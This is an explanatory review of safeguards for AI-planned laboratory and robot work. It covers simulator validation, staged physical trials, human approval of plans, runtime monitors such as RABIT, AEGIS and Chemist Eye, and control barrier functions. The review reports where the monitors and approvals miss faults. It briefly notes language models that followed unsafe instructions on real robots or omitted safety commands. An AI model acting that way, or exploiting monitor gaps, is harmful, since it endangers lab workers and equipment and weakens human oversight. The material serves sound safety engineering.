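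The recording used for the rebuilt simulators contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling. During training, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall. The policies also reached states and commands far from any in the recording, where the predictions were unreliable. Singh's test covered one robot and one gait and used no hardware, but a laboratory whose records come only from successful runs could have the same problem.

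Choosing the best of several plans adds a purely statistical problem. Among 20 equally good plans, one will probably look better than the others by luck. Vincent and colleagues show that if each plan has its own 95% bound, the confidence in the lowest bound can drop to 0.95^20, or about 36%. Using a stricter bound for each plan corrects this. For 20 plans, the bound is about 6/n instead of 3/n, so supporting a 1% bound takes 600 runs per plan instead of 300. This corrects for luck but not for plans that exploit simulator errors, because a plan that depends on a misplaced rack still passes all 600 runs.

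### How well simulations have predicted real robots

Robotics researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same policies in a simulator and on real robots. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The Spearman correlation compares rankings instead, and is 1 when the policies rank in the same order in both settings.

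SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early system for this purpose. It reduced the differences between simulation and reality in camera images and in how the arm responds to commands, and its ranking of policies matched the ranking from real trials in the original tests. Later tests on other tasks were less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, on nine tabletop tasks. The five policies tested were vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motions. The comparison includes 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones, with changes to the lighting and images, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object.

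| Simulator | Average Pearson | Spearman: images | Spearman: layout | Spearman: wording | Spearman: new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When the wording changed, VLA-Arena exactly reproduced the real robot's ranking of the five policies. When the images changed, it ranked GR00T N1.7 fourth and π0-FAST second, although they came first and last on the real robot. A developer who relied on this simulator would have chosen the wrong policy for a laboratory with variable lighting. Each entry in the table is weak evidence, though, because with only five policies a random ordering reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

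Other recent studies report closer agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026) gives a Pearson correlation of 0.91 over three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned simulator, reports 0.989 for eight policies compared with a public leaderboard of real-robot results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a video-generating model that correctly ranked eight versions of a policy in ordinary scenes. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports accurate rankings, based on six matched environments with 20 real runs per policy in each. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) provides much less evidence, since its direct comparison with real robots covered three policies on one task.

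Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real trials, and in 80%, 90% and 100% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, yet the third policy, which never fails in simulation, fails in 30% of real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) checks the predicted rates against real ones and finds an average error of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if all 90 sessions had tested one policy with an 80% success rate, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 4 points.

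These figures also describe averages over many trials, whereas a simulation gate has to judge one plan in one situation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that by pairing real trials with simulations of the same object in the same starting position. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on many other objects, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72 across objects. For a more general policy, it was 0.59 across combinations of objects and four starting positions.

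When the team then left out the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator had predicted that one position was harder than the rest, but its results gave no useful indication of which trials would go better among the easier positions. Similarly, in a laboratory whose plans are mostly sound, a simulator might detect gross errors but fail to distinguish a good plan from a slightly worse one.

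### Matching the simulator to the question

*ACE-CaP-0* (November 2026) describes experiments on when a developer should use simulation. The planner, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, wrote and revised programs for a two-armed robot to plug a charger into a socket. The researchers then froze each finished program and ran it 30 times on the real robot.

| How the planner developed the program | Real success | Development time |
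|---|---|---|
| On the real robot only | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 3.7 hours |
| In simulation first, then transferred | 0 of 30 | 3.5 hours |
| On the real robot, with simulation on demand | 30 of 30 (100%) | 2.6 hours |

When run on the real robot, the program developed in simulation could not even grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind region at close range. So the planner had spent ten rounds fitting its code to measurements that the real robot could not always provide. When the planner could run simulations on demand, it instead simulated one part of the task to answer a specific question, then checked the answer on the robot.

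How accurate a simulator must be depends on what it is used to check. A geometric simulator is enough to check whether the arm hits the rack, but checking whether the program can find the vial with a camera also requires realistic reflections on glass. A single "passed" label doesn't show which of these was checked, so a gate should record what each simulation checked.

The experiment is small, with one task and one development run for each method. The simulation-first planner could not revise its program after a real trial, while the others could have people reset the scene up to ten times. It also received its demonstrations at the start instead of on request. In a separate comparison without simulation, where only this differed, the success rate was 53.3% with demonstrations at the start and 86.7% with demonstrations on request. The advantage of simulation on demand over real trials alone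 is also uncertain. If the two programs were equally reliable, all four failures would still come from the same program about 11% of the time. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, 30 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

### What helps, and what it assumes

A laboratory can run the simulation with many parameter values and accept only plans that pass with all of them. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way and stopped training when the estimated bias was small enough. In the solubility test, varying the heat flow between 0.02 and 0.1 watts per degree gives final temperatures from about 55 °C to 62 °C, so the chemist knows that the result at 60 °C is doubtful. The method assumes that the true value lies within the chosen range and that the model includes all the physics that matters. If the model leaves out decomposition, for example, varying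 the heat flow will not show that the solid decomposes.

The spread between varied simulators can also be a warning. *SPiDR* (2025) uses this spread as the main term in a bound on the distance between simulated and real behaviour. But simulators that all omit the same reaction will agree and all be wrong. Singh also found that disagreement between networks was much better at ranking predictions by error than at measuring how large the errors were. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ranking, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

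Calibration adjusts the simulator to match real runs. The laboratory could heat a vial of plain ethanol, record the temperature every second, and choose the heat-flow value that best fits the curve. This assumes that later runs resemble the calibration runs. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) gives a typical example from walking robots, whose simulators can be accurate for slow gaits and inaccurate for fast ones. Some of the methods it covers use a few real trials, often fewer than 25, to learn where the simulator is accurate, and then limit the search to that region. These methods can miss a good plan that the simulator models badly.

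Morgenstein and Masetty (2026) warn in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that values calibrated for one simulator may not carry over to another. This may be partly because a fitted value can hide an error elsewhere in the model. For instance, if a simulator ignores evaporation from a vial, calibration will compensate by setting the heat loss to the air too high, and the fit will fail when a tight cap stops the evaporation.

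A simulator that fits data better does not necessarily produce better plans. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the working walking simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's next few states better than the original did, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh also ran a policy already known to work in each simulator, and how well it walked ranked the simulators much more accurately than their short-range errors did. All the simulators were derived from the same original, so this check may work less well elsewhere. Before trusting a changed simulator, a laboratory could similarly use it to replay old runs with known results, including failed ones.

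A safety margin based on past errors protects only against similar errors. If the simulated temperature was wrong by up to 4 °C in past runs, the gate can reject any plan with a predicted peak above 66 °C instead of 70 °C. But the plan with a predicted peak of 60 °C still passes, and the reaction omitted from the simulation heats the liquid to 72 °C.

Engineers can use statistics to measure how much protection a margin gives. In the method of *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), they choose N cases at random, compare the simulation with the real system in each, and record the largest difference. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the difference in a new case will stay within that value with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, N is 59. If the largest error in 59 random heating runs was 4 °C, engineers can be 95% confident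 that the margin of 4 °C is large enough for at least 95% of similar runs. This guarantee is useful, but its 5% limit is much weaker than the 0.01% that 30,000 simulated runs seem to support.

A single bound for all conditions can be too cautious in some and not cautious enough in others. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound that varies with the system's state and the command and holds with a stated probability. The gate could then allow a small margin for gentle heating and require a larger one near the boiling point. Applying such a bound to untested states requires assuming that the error changes gradually from one state to the next. A solid that is stable at 54 °C and decomposes at 55 °C may break that assumption.

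The 59-run guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the laboratory switches to a cheaper grade of ethanol or a different make of vial, the old runs may no longer be representative of new ones, and the laboratory has to measure the gap again.

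## Trials on stand-in equipment and approval for the real run

A simulator cannot reveal an error in its own model, so the next check on a plan has to be physical. The laboratory first runs the plan on stand-in equipment and materials, where mistakes do little harm, then moves towards the real ones a few changes at a time. If a run fails just after a change, the laboratory investigates that change first. Before the real run, a person reviews the plan and decides whether the run may start.

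### From a cheap copy to the real solid

The table gives one possible series of trials for the solubility test, with invented limits.

| Trial | What it can reveal for the first time | Result that sends the plan back |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copy of the equipment | A held vial hits something, or the gripper closes on nothing | Any unplanned contact, or a step that ends without the vial |
| Real equipment at low speed, with an empty vial | Wrong positions, a sticking door, a command that a device ignores | Any unplanned contact, or a device in an unexpected state |
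| Water and a harmless powder | Wrong amounts, leaks, liquid left in the tubing | An order for 5 mL of water delivers less than 4.95 g or more than 5.05 g |
| Real materials at a tenth of the amount | Decomposition, evaporation, a powder that sticks | The liquid gets hotter than the plate, or the vial loses too much weight |
| Full amount and full speed | Heat that builds up in the larger volume, a vial that slips | Any broken limit |

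Low speed makes collisions less harmful. An arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at a quarter of full speed it hits an obstacle with a sixteenth of the energy. But the forces from acceleration also fall to a sixteenth, so a vial that stays in the gripper during a slow run may slip at full speed. The laboratory therefore has to raise the speed in steps.

Water also behaves differently from ethanol, which has a lower surface tension and can drip from a tip that would hold water. Five millilitres of water needs about twice as much heat to warm by 1 °C as the same volume of ethanol, so a heating time chosen with water would be too long for the real run.

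A heat problem may not show up in a small-scale trial. A tenth of the volume, in a smaller vial of the same shape, has about 2.2 times as much surface per millilitre, so it loses heat faster. A decomposing solid might warm 0.5 mL of ethanol only slightly but overheat 5 mL.

After a failure, the corrected plan should return to the earliest check that the correction could affect. A plan with a new gripper height has to go back to the collision simulator, but one with a new heating time can restart at the heat simulation.

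The physical trials in *Self-Building Labs* exposed a fault that planning in the digital twin had not revealed. The AI system had to open the sample drawer of an instrument designed for human hands. It planned to pull the drawer with magnets, but they detached before the drawer was fully open. The system then switched to hooking one finger of the gripper behind the drawer's front panel.

On another platform, the system tested the timing of liquid flow with only solvent in the tubes and the reaction lamp off. Its predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds for twelve passages of liquid that it had not used for calibration, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. Trials like these check the plumbing at low risk but cannot show how the reagents will behave. Some devices also failed without reporting an error, so a trial needs a sensor, a camera or a person to confirm that each step happened.

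### Frugal twins

In *Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science*, Lo, Baird and colleagues (2024) called cheap physical copies "frugal twins", by analogy with digital twins. They listed 25 low-cost self-driving laboratories, many of them for teaching, ranging from a $50 device that mixes coloured light to a $30,000 modular synthesis robot.

Stand-in equipment is cheaper because it is less capable or less precise. For example, a chocolate printer can stand in for a metal alloy printer in tests of the software that chooses and prints each mixture, but not in tests of anything that depends on high temperatures. Some equipment has no useful cheap substitute. In 2024, Lo and colleagues knew of no instrument for $10,000 or less that could reliably identify unknown compounds.

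### RABIT's checks before and after each command

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, a 2024 conference paper by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, combined a cheap copy of laboratory equipment with a simulator and a working laboratory. RABIT guards against mistakes in the Python scripts that researchers write for the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia. The lab's equipment resembles that of the solubility test and includes a robot arm, a hotplate and a dosing device. The dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Five of the six language models tested with PRISM omitted similar commands, so RABIT's method is relevant to AI planners, although its tests used only human errors.

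The team took rules from three months of recorded commands, checks in existing scripts, and the laboratory's researchers. When a rule from the recordings conflicted with the researchers' criteria, the team used the researchers' criteria. Eleven rules apply to most laboratories, and two of these match the guards on the dosing device's door in the model-checking example. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid can be added to a container only if it already holds solid.

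RABIT intercepts each command before it reaches the hardware and checks the command's preconditions against the recorded state of the devices. For an arm movement, it can also use a simulator to check the path for collisions. If the command passes, RABIT calculates the state that should follow, sends the command, and queries the devices for their actual state. It treats any mismatch as a malfunction. A failed check stops the experiment, and stopping can itself be dangerous if the arm is holding something volatile.

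Without the simulator, the checks added about 0.03 seconds, or 1.5%. With it, they added about 2 seconds, or 112%, mainly because each collision check went through a graphical interface. If each of the 11,382 operations in AutoDNA's run needed a check, the delays would total about 6 minutes without the simulator and more than 6 hours with it. Wattoo and colleagues considered the longer delay acceptable for testing and planned to bypass the interface in regular use.

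A bug in RABIT's checks could have wrecked the equipment it was meant to protect, so the team tested it in three stages. They started with the arm manufacturer's simulator, adding the other devices as boxes. Next they built a testbed with two inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy versions of the devices. The last stage was the production laboratory. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page by the research group Systopia, lists the testbed's normal routines. In one, a single arm moves a vial through dosing and shaking. In the others, two arms work in turn, or at the same time in separate areas.

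### Sixteen planted bugs

The team first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT caught every violation. A collaborator then acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 (81%) after they added the simulator, and it never gave a false alarm.

RABIT caught every mistake involving the dosing device's door. It missed a collision in which one arm moved close to the vial rack while the other was already there. To predict the collision, RABIT would have needed the positions of both arms in one coordinate system, but the arms came from different manufacturers and had low precision. When the team converted their coordinates to a common system, the positions were off by 3 cm on average, more than the width of many vials.

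The team instead kept the arms apart. One method lets only one arm move at a time while the other stays in its rest position, and RABIT treats the resting arm as a solid box. The second method puts a virtual wall between the arms, so both can move but neither can enter the other's space. Both methods prevent the collision without accurate shared coordinates, but the arms can no longer work closely together.

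Another bug lowered the height at which an arm picked up and placed a vial. RABIT stopped the arm when its gripper was empty. When the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform and broke before RABIT raised an alarm, because RABIT had not accounted for the vial's length, an error the team then corrected. Their simulator was not suited to checking held objects, so finding this fault required a physical trial, and the only damage on the testbed was the broken vial.

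In another case, the arm never picked up the vial, and the experiment continued without it. The gripper had no pressure sensor and there was no camera, so RABIT's check after the command could not detect the missing vial. One arm also silently skipped a move to a position it could not reach, which is dangerous if the move was a detour around an obstacle. RABIT missed the skipped move on the testbed but caught the resulting collision when the team replayed it in the simulator.

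The first result, 8 of 16, is probably the best guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar bugs, because the team made its changes after seeing what RABIT had missed. With so few bugs, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in practice. More encouragingly, RABIT caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, though only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals.

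People can also make errors when describing a laboratory to RABIT. A Hein Lab researcher took about three hours to enter the equipment details, and finding the mistakes took about four more. One mistake was a location entered with a minus sign instead of a plus.

### From human programmers to AI planners

AI systems have since begun to write the programs that such checks have to control. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The agent tries its programs in a digital twin before running them on the real machines, and a separate layer of code enforces the safety limits.

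*Self-Building Labs* addresses two of RABIT's gaps. Before the arm carries a plate, the software checks that the gripper is open 123 mm, within 1 mm, and that the gripper detects an object. This could reveal a missing or crooked plate, but the paper evaluates the check only in simulation. On real equipment, one robot arm passed a vial to another, following a motion planned in the digital twin. The handover requires the accurate shared coordinates that RABIT's testbed lacked. But both arms came from the same manufacturer, and one successful handover does not show how often handovers would fail.

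### What a reviewer needs to see

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists four conditions to check before a physical action. The system must have reliable information about the state of the world, the action must be physically feasible, the action must obey the task's constraints, and someone must be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards.

For the heating step of the solubility test, a reviewer could use a screen with this information:

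- The plate will go to 64 °C, and the limit for the liquid is 70 °C.
- Nobody has tested this batch of the solid above 25 °C.
- A camera image from 20 seconds ago shows a vented cap on the vial.
- The simulation covered heating but not decomposition.
- If the solid decomposes, the laboratory loses all 100 mg.

A list of device commands would contain only the first temperature. The second and fourth items matter most here, because the reviewer learns from them what nobody has checked.

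A person can approve several steps at once. In the solubility test, one approval of the plan could cover the first five steps. Heating an untested solid is irreversible, so it needs its own approval just before it starts, when the readings are current. A person should also make the decision if a reading is missing, if the planner proposes changing a limit, or if the plan depends on something that no sensor measures, such as whether the right bottle is in the rack. In *Self-Building Labs*, for example, an operator had to help establish how far a needle could descend, because the camera images alone did not show it.

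The reviewer also can't assume that the planner would have refused a dangerous request. *Self-Building Labs* cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

### Approving a whole plan at a particle accelerator

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that has the language model write a complete plan before it uses any tool. With plan review switched on, an operator can approve, edit or reject each step. The software saves its state while it waits, so the work can resume from the same point.

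Osprey runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in California that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. A person must approve every step that controls the machine, but steps that only read data can run without approval.

In one example, a user asked for the largest and smallest gaps recorded over three days in the accelerator's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets that make the electron beam give off X-rays. Osprey then had to write a script that moved each device between these gaps while measuring the size of the beam. An operator who approves the plan at the start cannot see the gap values, because the plan's first step is to look them up. The operator therefore needs to give a second approval just before the machine moves, when the script contains the actual numbers and Osprey can show the code.

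Operators can change the review and approval settings during use with a short command. This saves time on harmless work, but a laboratory should not let one person in a hurry turn off approval for an irreversible step.

### When an approval stops being valid

An approval applies to one plan in one situation. *ADF-EA* (2026), a proposed system for AI agents that control devices, ties each decision to a specific plan, a specific device service, and the state recorded at the time. If the state changes later, the software must check again, or the device's own protection must cover the change. The agent's claim that an earlier step succeeded does not count as evidence that it did.

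Software can detect changes to a plan by using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing "5 mL" to "50 mL" changes the fingerprint too. *Self-Building Labs* used this method for a 236-command protocol that made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. According to the project's web page, researchers had approved the plans. The system recorded the hash of the reviewed protocol, and the control software was set to reject any altered version. The system also required the equipment to be ready and idle before the run.

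A hash can detect a change to the file but not a wrong bottle in the rack, so the approval also needs conditions on the laboratory's state. Conditions on measurements have to be ranges, because readings vary slightly. For example, approval to heat the vial could last up to 30 minutes, but only while the room is between 18 and 26 °C and the same vial, with its vented cap, is on the same hotplate.

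Permission can also end after a machine has started to move. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) simulates an excavator whose dumping site closes 2.8 seconds after the software sends the command to dump. A gate that checked permission only when sending the command let the excavator drop 1.23 cubic metres into the closed site. A version that kept checking detected the closure at its next control cycle and stopped the machine. But the simulation paused the excavator while the software worked out how to stop, and a real machine would have kept moving during that time.

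### Approving limits instead of steps

When an agent must make many small decisions, a person can approve the limits once and let the agent choose within them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. People prepared 28 small wells, 24 with reaction mixtures and 4 as controls. An AI agent chose the order in which to measure them with an instrument that separates compounds and identifies them by mass.

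The researcher approved the goal, the method, the allowed wells, and the volume and number of injections. A separate switch allowed the agent to act. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results.

The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and software checks refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes. One was an attempt to measure before the researcher had switched the agent on. The rest were mostly repeated requests, requests for wells already in the queue, and conflicts with another user of the instrument. The checks worked, but none of these cases tested whether they would stop a hazardous experiment, and Liu and colleagues say the checks do not assess chemical hazards. A single approval was reasonable here because a poor choice wasted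 only one short measurement, but an agent that could heat unknown solids would need much narrower limits.

About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The researcher had consented to the change, and the campaign used only 20 injections in the end. But software that can alter the record this way could also do so by mistake. Storing a hash of the approved limits would make any later change void the approval until a person renewed it.

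The limits can also influence what the agent does long before it reaches them. Liu and colleagues later replayed the recorded measurements to the agent with different injection limits. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, but with a limit of 28, enough to measure everything, it went through the plate in order and reached that well only at its 21st. The result with the limit of 28 comes from a single run, but it suggests that a reviewer who approves a generous limit may change how the agent searches as well as how long it searches. The physical campaign did not test the emergency stop.

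### Whether reviewers catch errors

Hellert and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *Self-Building Labs* do not report how many bad plans their reviewers stopped or let through, so their results cannot show whether human approval works. Individual cases are mixed. A person found the missing step in PRISM's protocol and the layered dye in VERID's wells, but the Hein Lab researcher entered a wrong sign in a file meant to prevent collisions.

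Reviewers may come to approve plans out of habit. If 1 plan in 200 is faulty, a reviewer who approves every plan unread will be right 99.5% of the time, and the approval record will look much like a careful reviewer's. Too many warnings can also lead people to abandon a safeguard. A second laboratory that Wattoo and colleagues visited had stopped using its safety sensors because of possible false alarms and malfunctions.

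Asking for more approvals would probably make this worse. Approving AutoDNA's 11,382 operations one by one would take about 32 hours at 10 seconds each. *Self-Building Labs* also calls continuous human inspection impractical at the speed agents work, and proposes that software handle routine checks so people can concentrate on unresolved questions.

A laboratory can test its reviewers by planting errors, as the RABIT team did to test its software. It could occasionally insert a plan with a sealed vial or a tenfold dose among the real ones, and block that plan from reaching the hardware even if the reviewer approves it. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of similar errors. If the reviewer approves half of the planted plans, the laboratory should not count human approval as a safeguard until it has changed what the reviewer sees or how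 often it asks for approval.

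## Watching and limiting the actions as they happen

Any check made before a run, including a reviewer's approval, applies only to the state of the laboratory at the time of the check. If a colleague later swaps the vented cap for a sealed one, the check no longer holds when the heater switches on. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

A shorter gap between a check and the step that follows lowers the risk. If people reach into the work area at random, an average of once every two hours, the chance that someone has done so since the last check is about 0.3% after 20 seconds and 22% after 30 minutes. A fresh check just before a step helps a lot, but it cannot catch problems that start during the step. During half an hour of heating, the vent can clog or the solid can start to decompose, so the laboratory also needs safeguards that work during the run. Some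 compare measurements with expectations, some restrict the commands, and some cut the power regardless of what the software does.

### Comparing the run with the prediction

A runtime monitor is a program that compares what is happening with what is allowed or expected, and intervenes when the two don't match. LabGuard checks each action before it starts, and RABIT queries the devices after each command. A long step such as heating needs a monitor that takes readings throughout.

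A monitor can give an earlier warning if it compares readings with the predicted temperature rather than with the limit. In the solubility test, suppose the liquid should stay at 60 °C, but the solid decomposes and releases its 150 joules over 75 seconds, which warms the liquid by 0.2 °C per second if no heat escapes. A monitor that checks only the 70 °C limit raises the alarm after 50 seconds. One that allows a 2.5 °C deviation from the prediction raises it after 12.5 seconds, at 62.5 °C.

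A smaller tolerance gives an even earlier warning but causes more false alarms. Suppose the thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the monitor takes a reading every second. A tolerance of 1 °C would cause about 80 false alarms in half an hour. A tolerance of 2.5 °C would cause a false alarm in about one of every thousand half-hour runs, and would delay the real alarm by only 7.5 seconds. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors, so they do not apply to a thermometer that slowly drifts.

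A mismatch also does not show whether the process, the prediction or the sensor is at fault. If the difference is systematic, *Safe-SDL* proposes restricting operations until someone has explained it. A second thermometer of a different type can help identify a sensor fault, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

Many instruments send no readings. Joshi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Universal Closed-Loop Sensors for Laboratory Instruments*, points out that hotplates, syringe pumps and centrifuges often show their state only through dials, lights or liquid levels meant for human eyes. A vision-language model with a camera could read these, but such models still make many mistakes. In *From Sensing to Reasoning*, no model exceeded 80% overall accuracy on tests covering readiness checks, standard tasks and unsafe instructions.

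A video monitor works better when it has a description of what should be happening. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety*, gave a monitor the written protocol and the safety rules for each step. Its missing rate fell from 65% with video alone to about 34%, which is still too high for the monitor to be the only safeguard.

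### AEGIS and the half-empty pipette

Liquid-handling robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000, from makers such as Hamilton and Tecan, can measure the pressure in a pipette as it draws and dispenses liquid. The low-cost Opentrons OT-2 has no such sensor, so it continues its program even if a tip is missing or half the liquid stays in the tip. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such errors with an ordinary webcam.

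AEGIS also checks the robot's program before the run. A language model compares the code with 22 rules, such as changing tips between a DNA sample and the DNA-free control. All five language models tested found all 13 planted errors. They also found real errors in two official tutorial programs that the team had counted as correct. The written rules mainly reduced false alarms, from 3–8 per model to 1–3.

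During the run, the webcam takes one picture per second. For each well, the software crops the pictures to the pipette tip at four moments, from drawing the liquid to lifting away after dispensing. A statistical model fitted only to normal transfers then reconstructs these cropped pictures from 15 typical patterns. A poor reconstruction suggests that the transfer was unusual.

On recorded transfers from plates the model had not seen, this scorer caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64%) and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells (60%). Setty and colleagues report that 79% of its alarms were correct, but 36 of the 46 wells were failures, so picking wells at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The scores do contain some information, since a failed well scored higher than a normal one about 80% of the time. However, it is difficult to choose an alarm threshold that works on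 a new plate.

The scorer therefore cannot pause the robot in live use. Instead, it sends suspicious wells to a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause. Setty and colleagues also tested sending every well to the model, at a cost of about $10 per 96-well plate. The table shows how many of five deliberate failures each version caught.

| Planted failure | Scorer first, then the model | Model checks every well |
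|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Part of the red dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the yellow dye left in the tip | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the water left in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No red dye drawn up | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The vision-language model was good at spotting dye left in a tip. It was worse at detecting when the pipette had drawn up nothing, because a tip that was never filled looks the same after dispensing as one that emptied normally. The samples are small, and a result of 3 out of 5 is consistent with a true detection rate between 23% and 88%. The model also paused one run because of a normal well of water.

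Water is hard to see in a transparent tip, and ethanol would probably be just as hard. In the solubility test, a balance would be a better monitor than a camera. Five millilitres of ethanol weighs about 3.9 g, so a balance that reads to 0.01 g would easily detect a missing half millilitre.

AEGIS also reacts slowly. It takes about 9.5 seconds to order a pause, and the robot then stops only at the next break in its program, on average 13.3 seconds after the fault. If the program reuses the tip, the robot may already have contaminated the next well. A 13-second delay is acceptable when a failure spoils one well, but an arm moving at half a metre per second would reach an obstacle long before the pause.

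### Chemist Eye and the fallen colleague

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors people and mobile robots in a laboratory at the University of Liverpool. It uses cameras to check for workers without lab coats and people who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to check for overheating in places such as hotplates. Depending on the hazard, the system plays a spoken warning, stops the robots, messages the staff, or moves the robots out of the way.

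*Chemist Eye* reports 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where the robots should go. Its 2025 preprint reported 97% for spotting hazards, before the team added images with several people and partly hidden bodies. On these harder images, the two vision-language models run on local computers scored 83% to 90%.

Even the better of the two at recognising collapsed people wrongly flagged 17% of the images in which nobody had collapsed. It took about 12 seconds per image, so checking continuously would produce about 50 false alarms an hour if the laboratory looked like the test images. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number but delay the response. A conventional vision program took 0.009 seconds per image and wrongly flagged only about 2%, but it missed more than a third of the collapsed people.

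The 95% for decisions applies only when ordinary software had first removed unsafe positions from the list of places to send the robots. In the fire tests, the two local models succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with the filtered list, but in only 28 of 80 without it. Some of their unfiltered choices put robots close to the fire. Most of the safety therefore came from the filter, and a fixed rule that sent each robot to the nearest free position on the filtered list might do as well. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues argue that a vision-language model can adapt to a new laboratory map without new rules. This is useful, but the filter would still need the locations of the unsafe places.

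All the tests used recorded images and simulated robot positions, because starting a real fire would be too dangerous. The infrared data arrive within about 0.3 seconds, but the models usually take several seconds to respond, and a solvent fire can spread before the robots have moved. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy for autonomous safety decisions, and they keep smoke detectors and emergency shut-offs as the main protection. Using the system to alert people seems reasonable, provided false alarms are rare enough that people keep responding.

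### Slowing down before the limit

A control barrier function prevents a system from crossing a safety limit by restricting commands more and more as the system approaches it. A monitor that reacts only after the limit is crossed acts too late. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the theory. An engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may use only commands that keep h from falling too fast.

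Suppose the laboratory replaces its hotplate with a heater that delivers up to 5 watts directly to the liquid. At about 10 joules per degree, the liquid's temperature T can then rise by at most 0.5 °C per second. The limit is 70 °C, and the margin is:

h = 70 − T

The simplest condition, that h must never decrease, would forbid all heating. The control barrier condition instead lets h decrease in proportion to its size:

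dh/dt ≥ −0.02 × h

Since the limit is constant, h falls exactly as fast as T rises, so dh/dt = −dT/dt. Substituting this gives the permitted heating rate:

dT/dt ≤ 0.02 × (70 − T)

The table shows what happens if the planner always asks for full power and no heat escapes.

| Liquid temperature | Margin h | Permitted rate | Actual rate | Time reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 50 °C | 1.0 °C/s | 0.5 °C/s | 0 s |
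| 45 °C | 25 °C | 0.5 °C/s | 0.5 °C/s | 50 s |
| 60 °C | 10 °C | 0.2 °C/s | 0.2 °C/s | 96 s |
| 69 °C | 1 °C | 0.02 °C/s | 0.02 °C/s | 211 s |

Up to 45 °C, the condition has no effect because the heater cannot exceed the permitted rate. Above 45 °C, the margin shrinks by at most 2% of its current value each second. In the worst case, it follows the curve h(t) = h(0) × e^(−0.02t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The liquid therefore stays below 70 °C whatever commands the planner sends.

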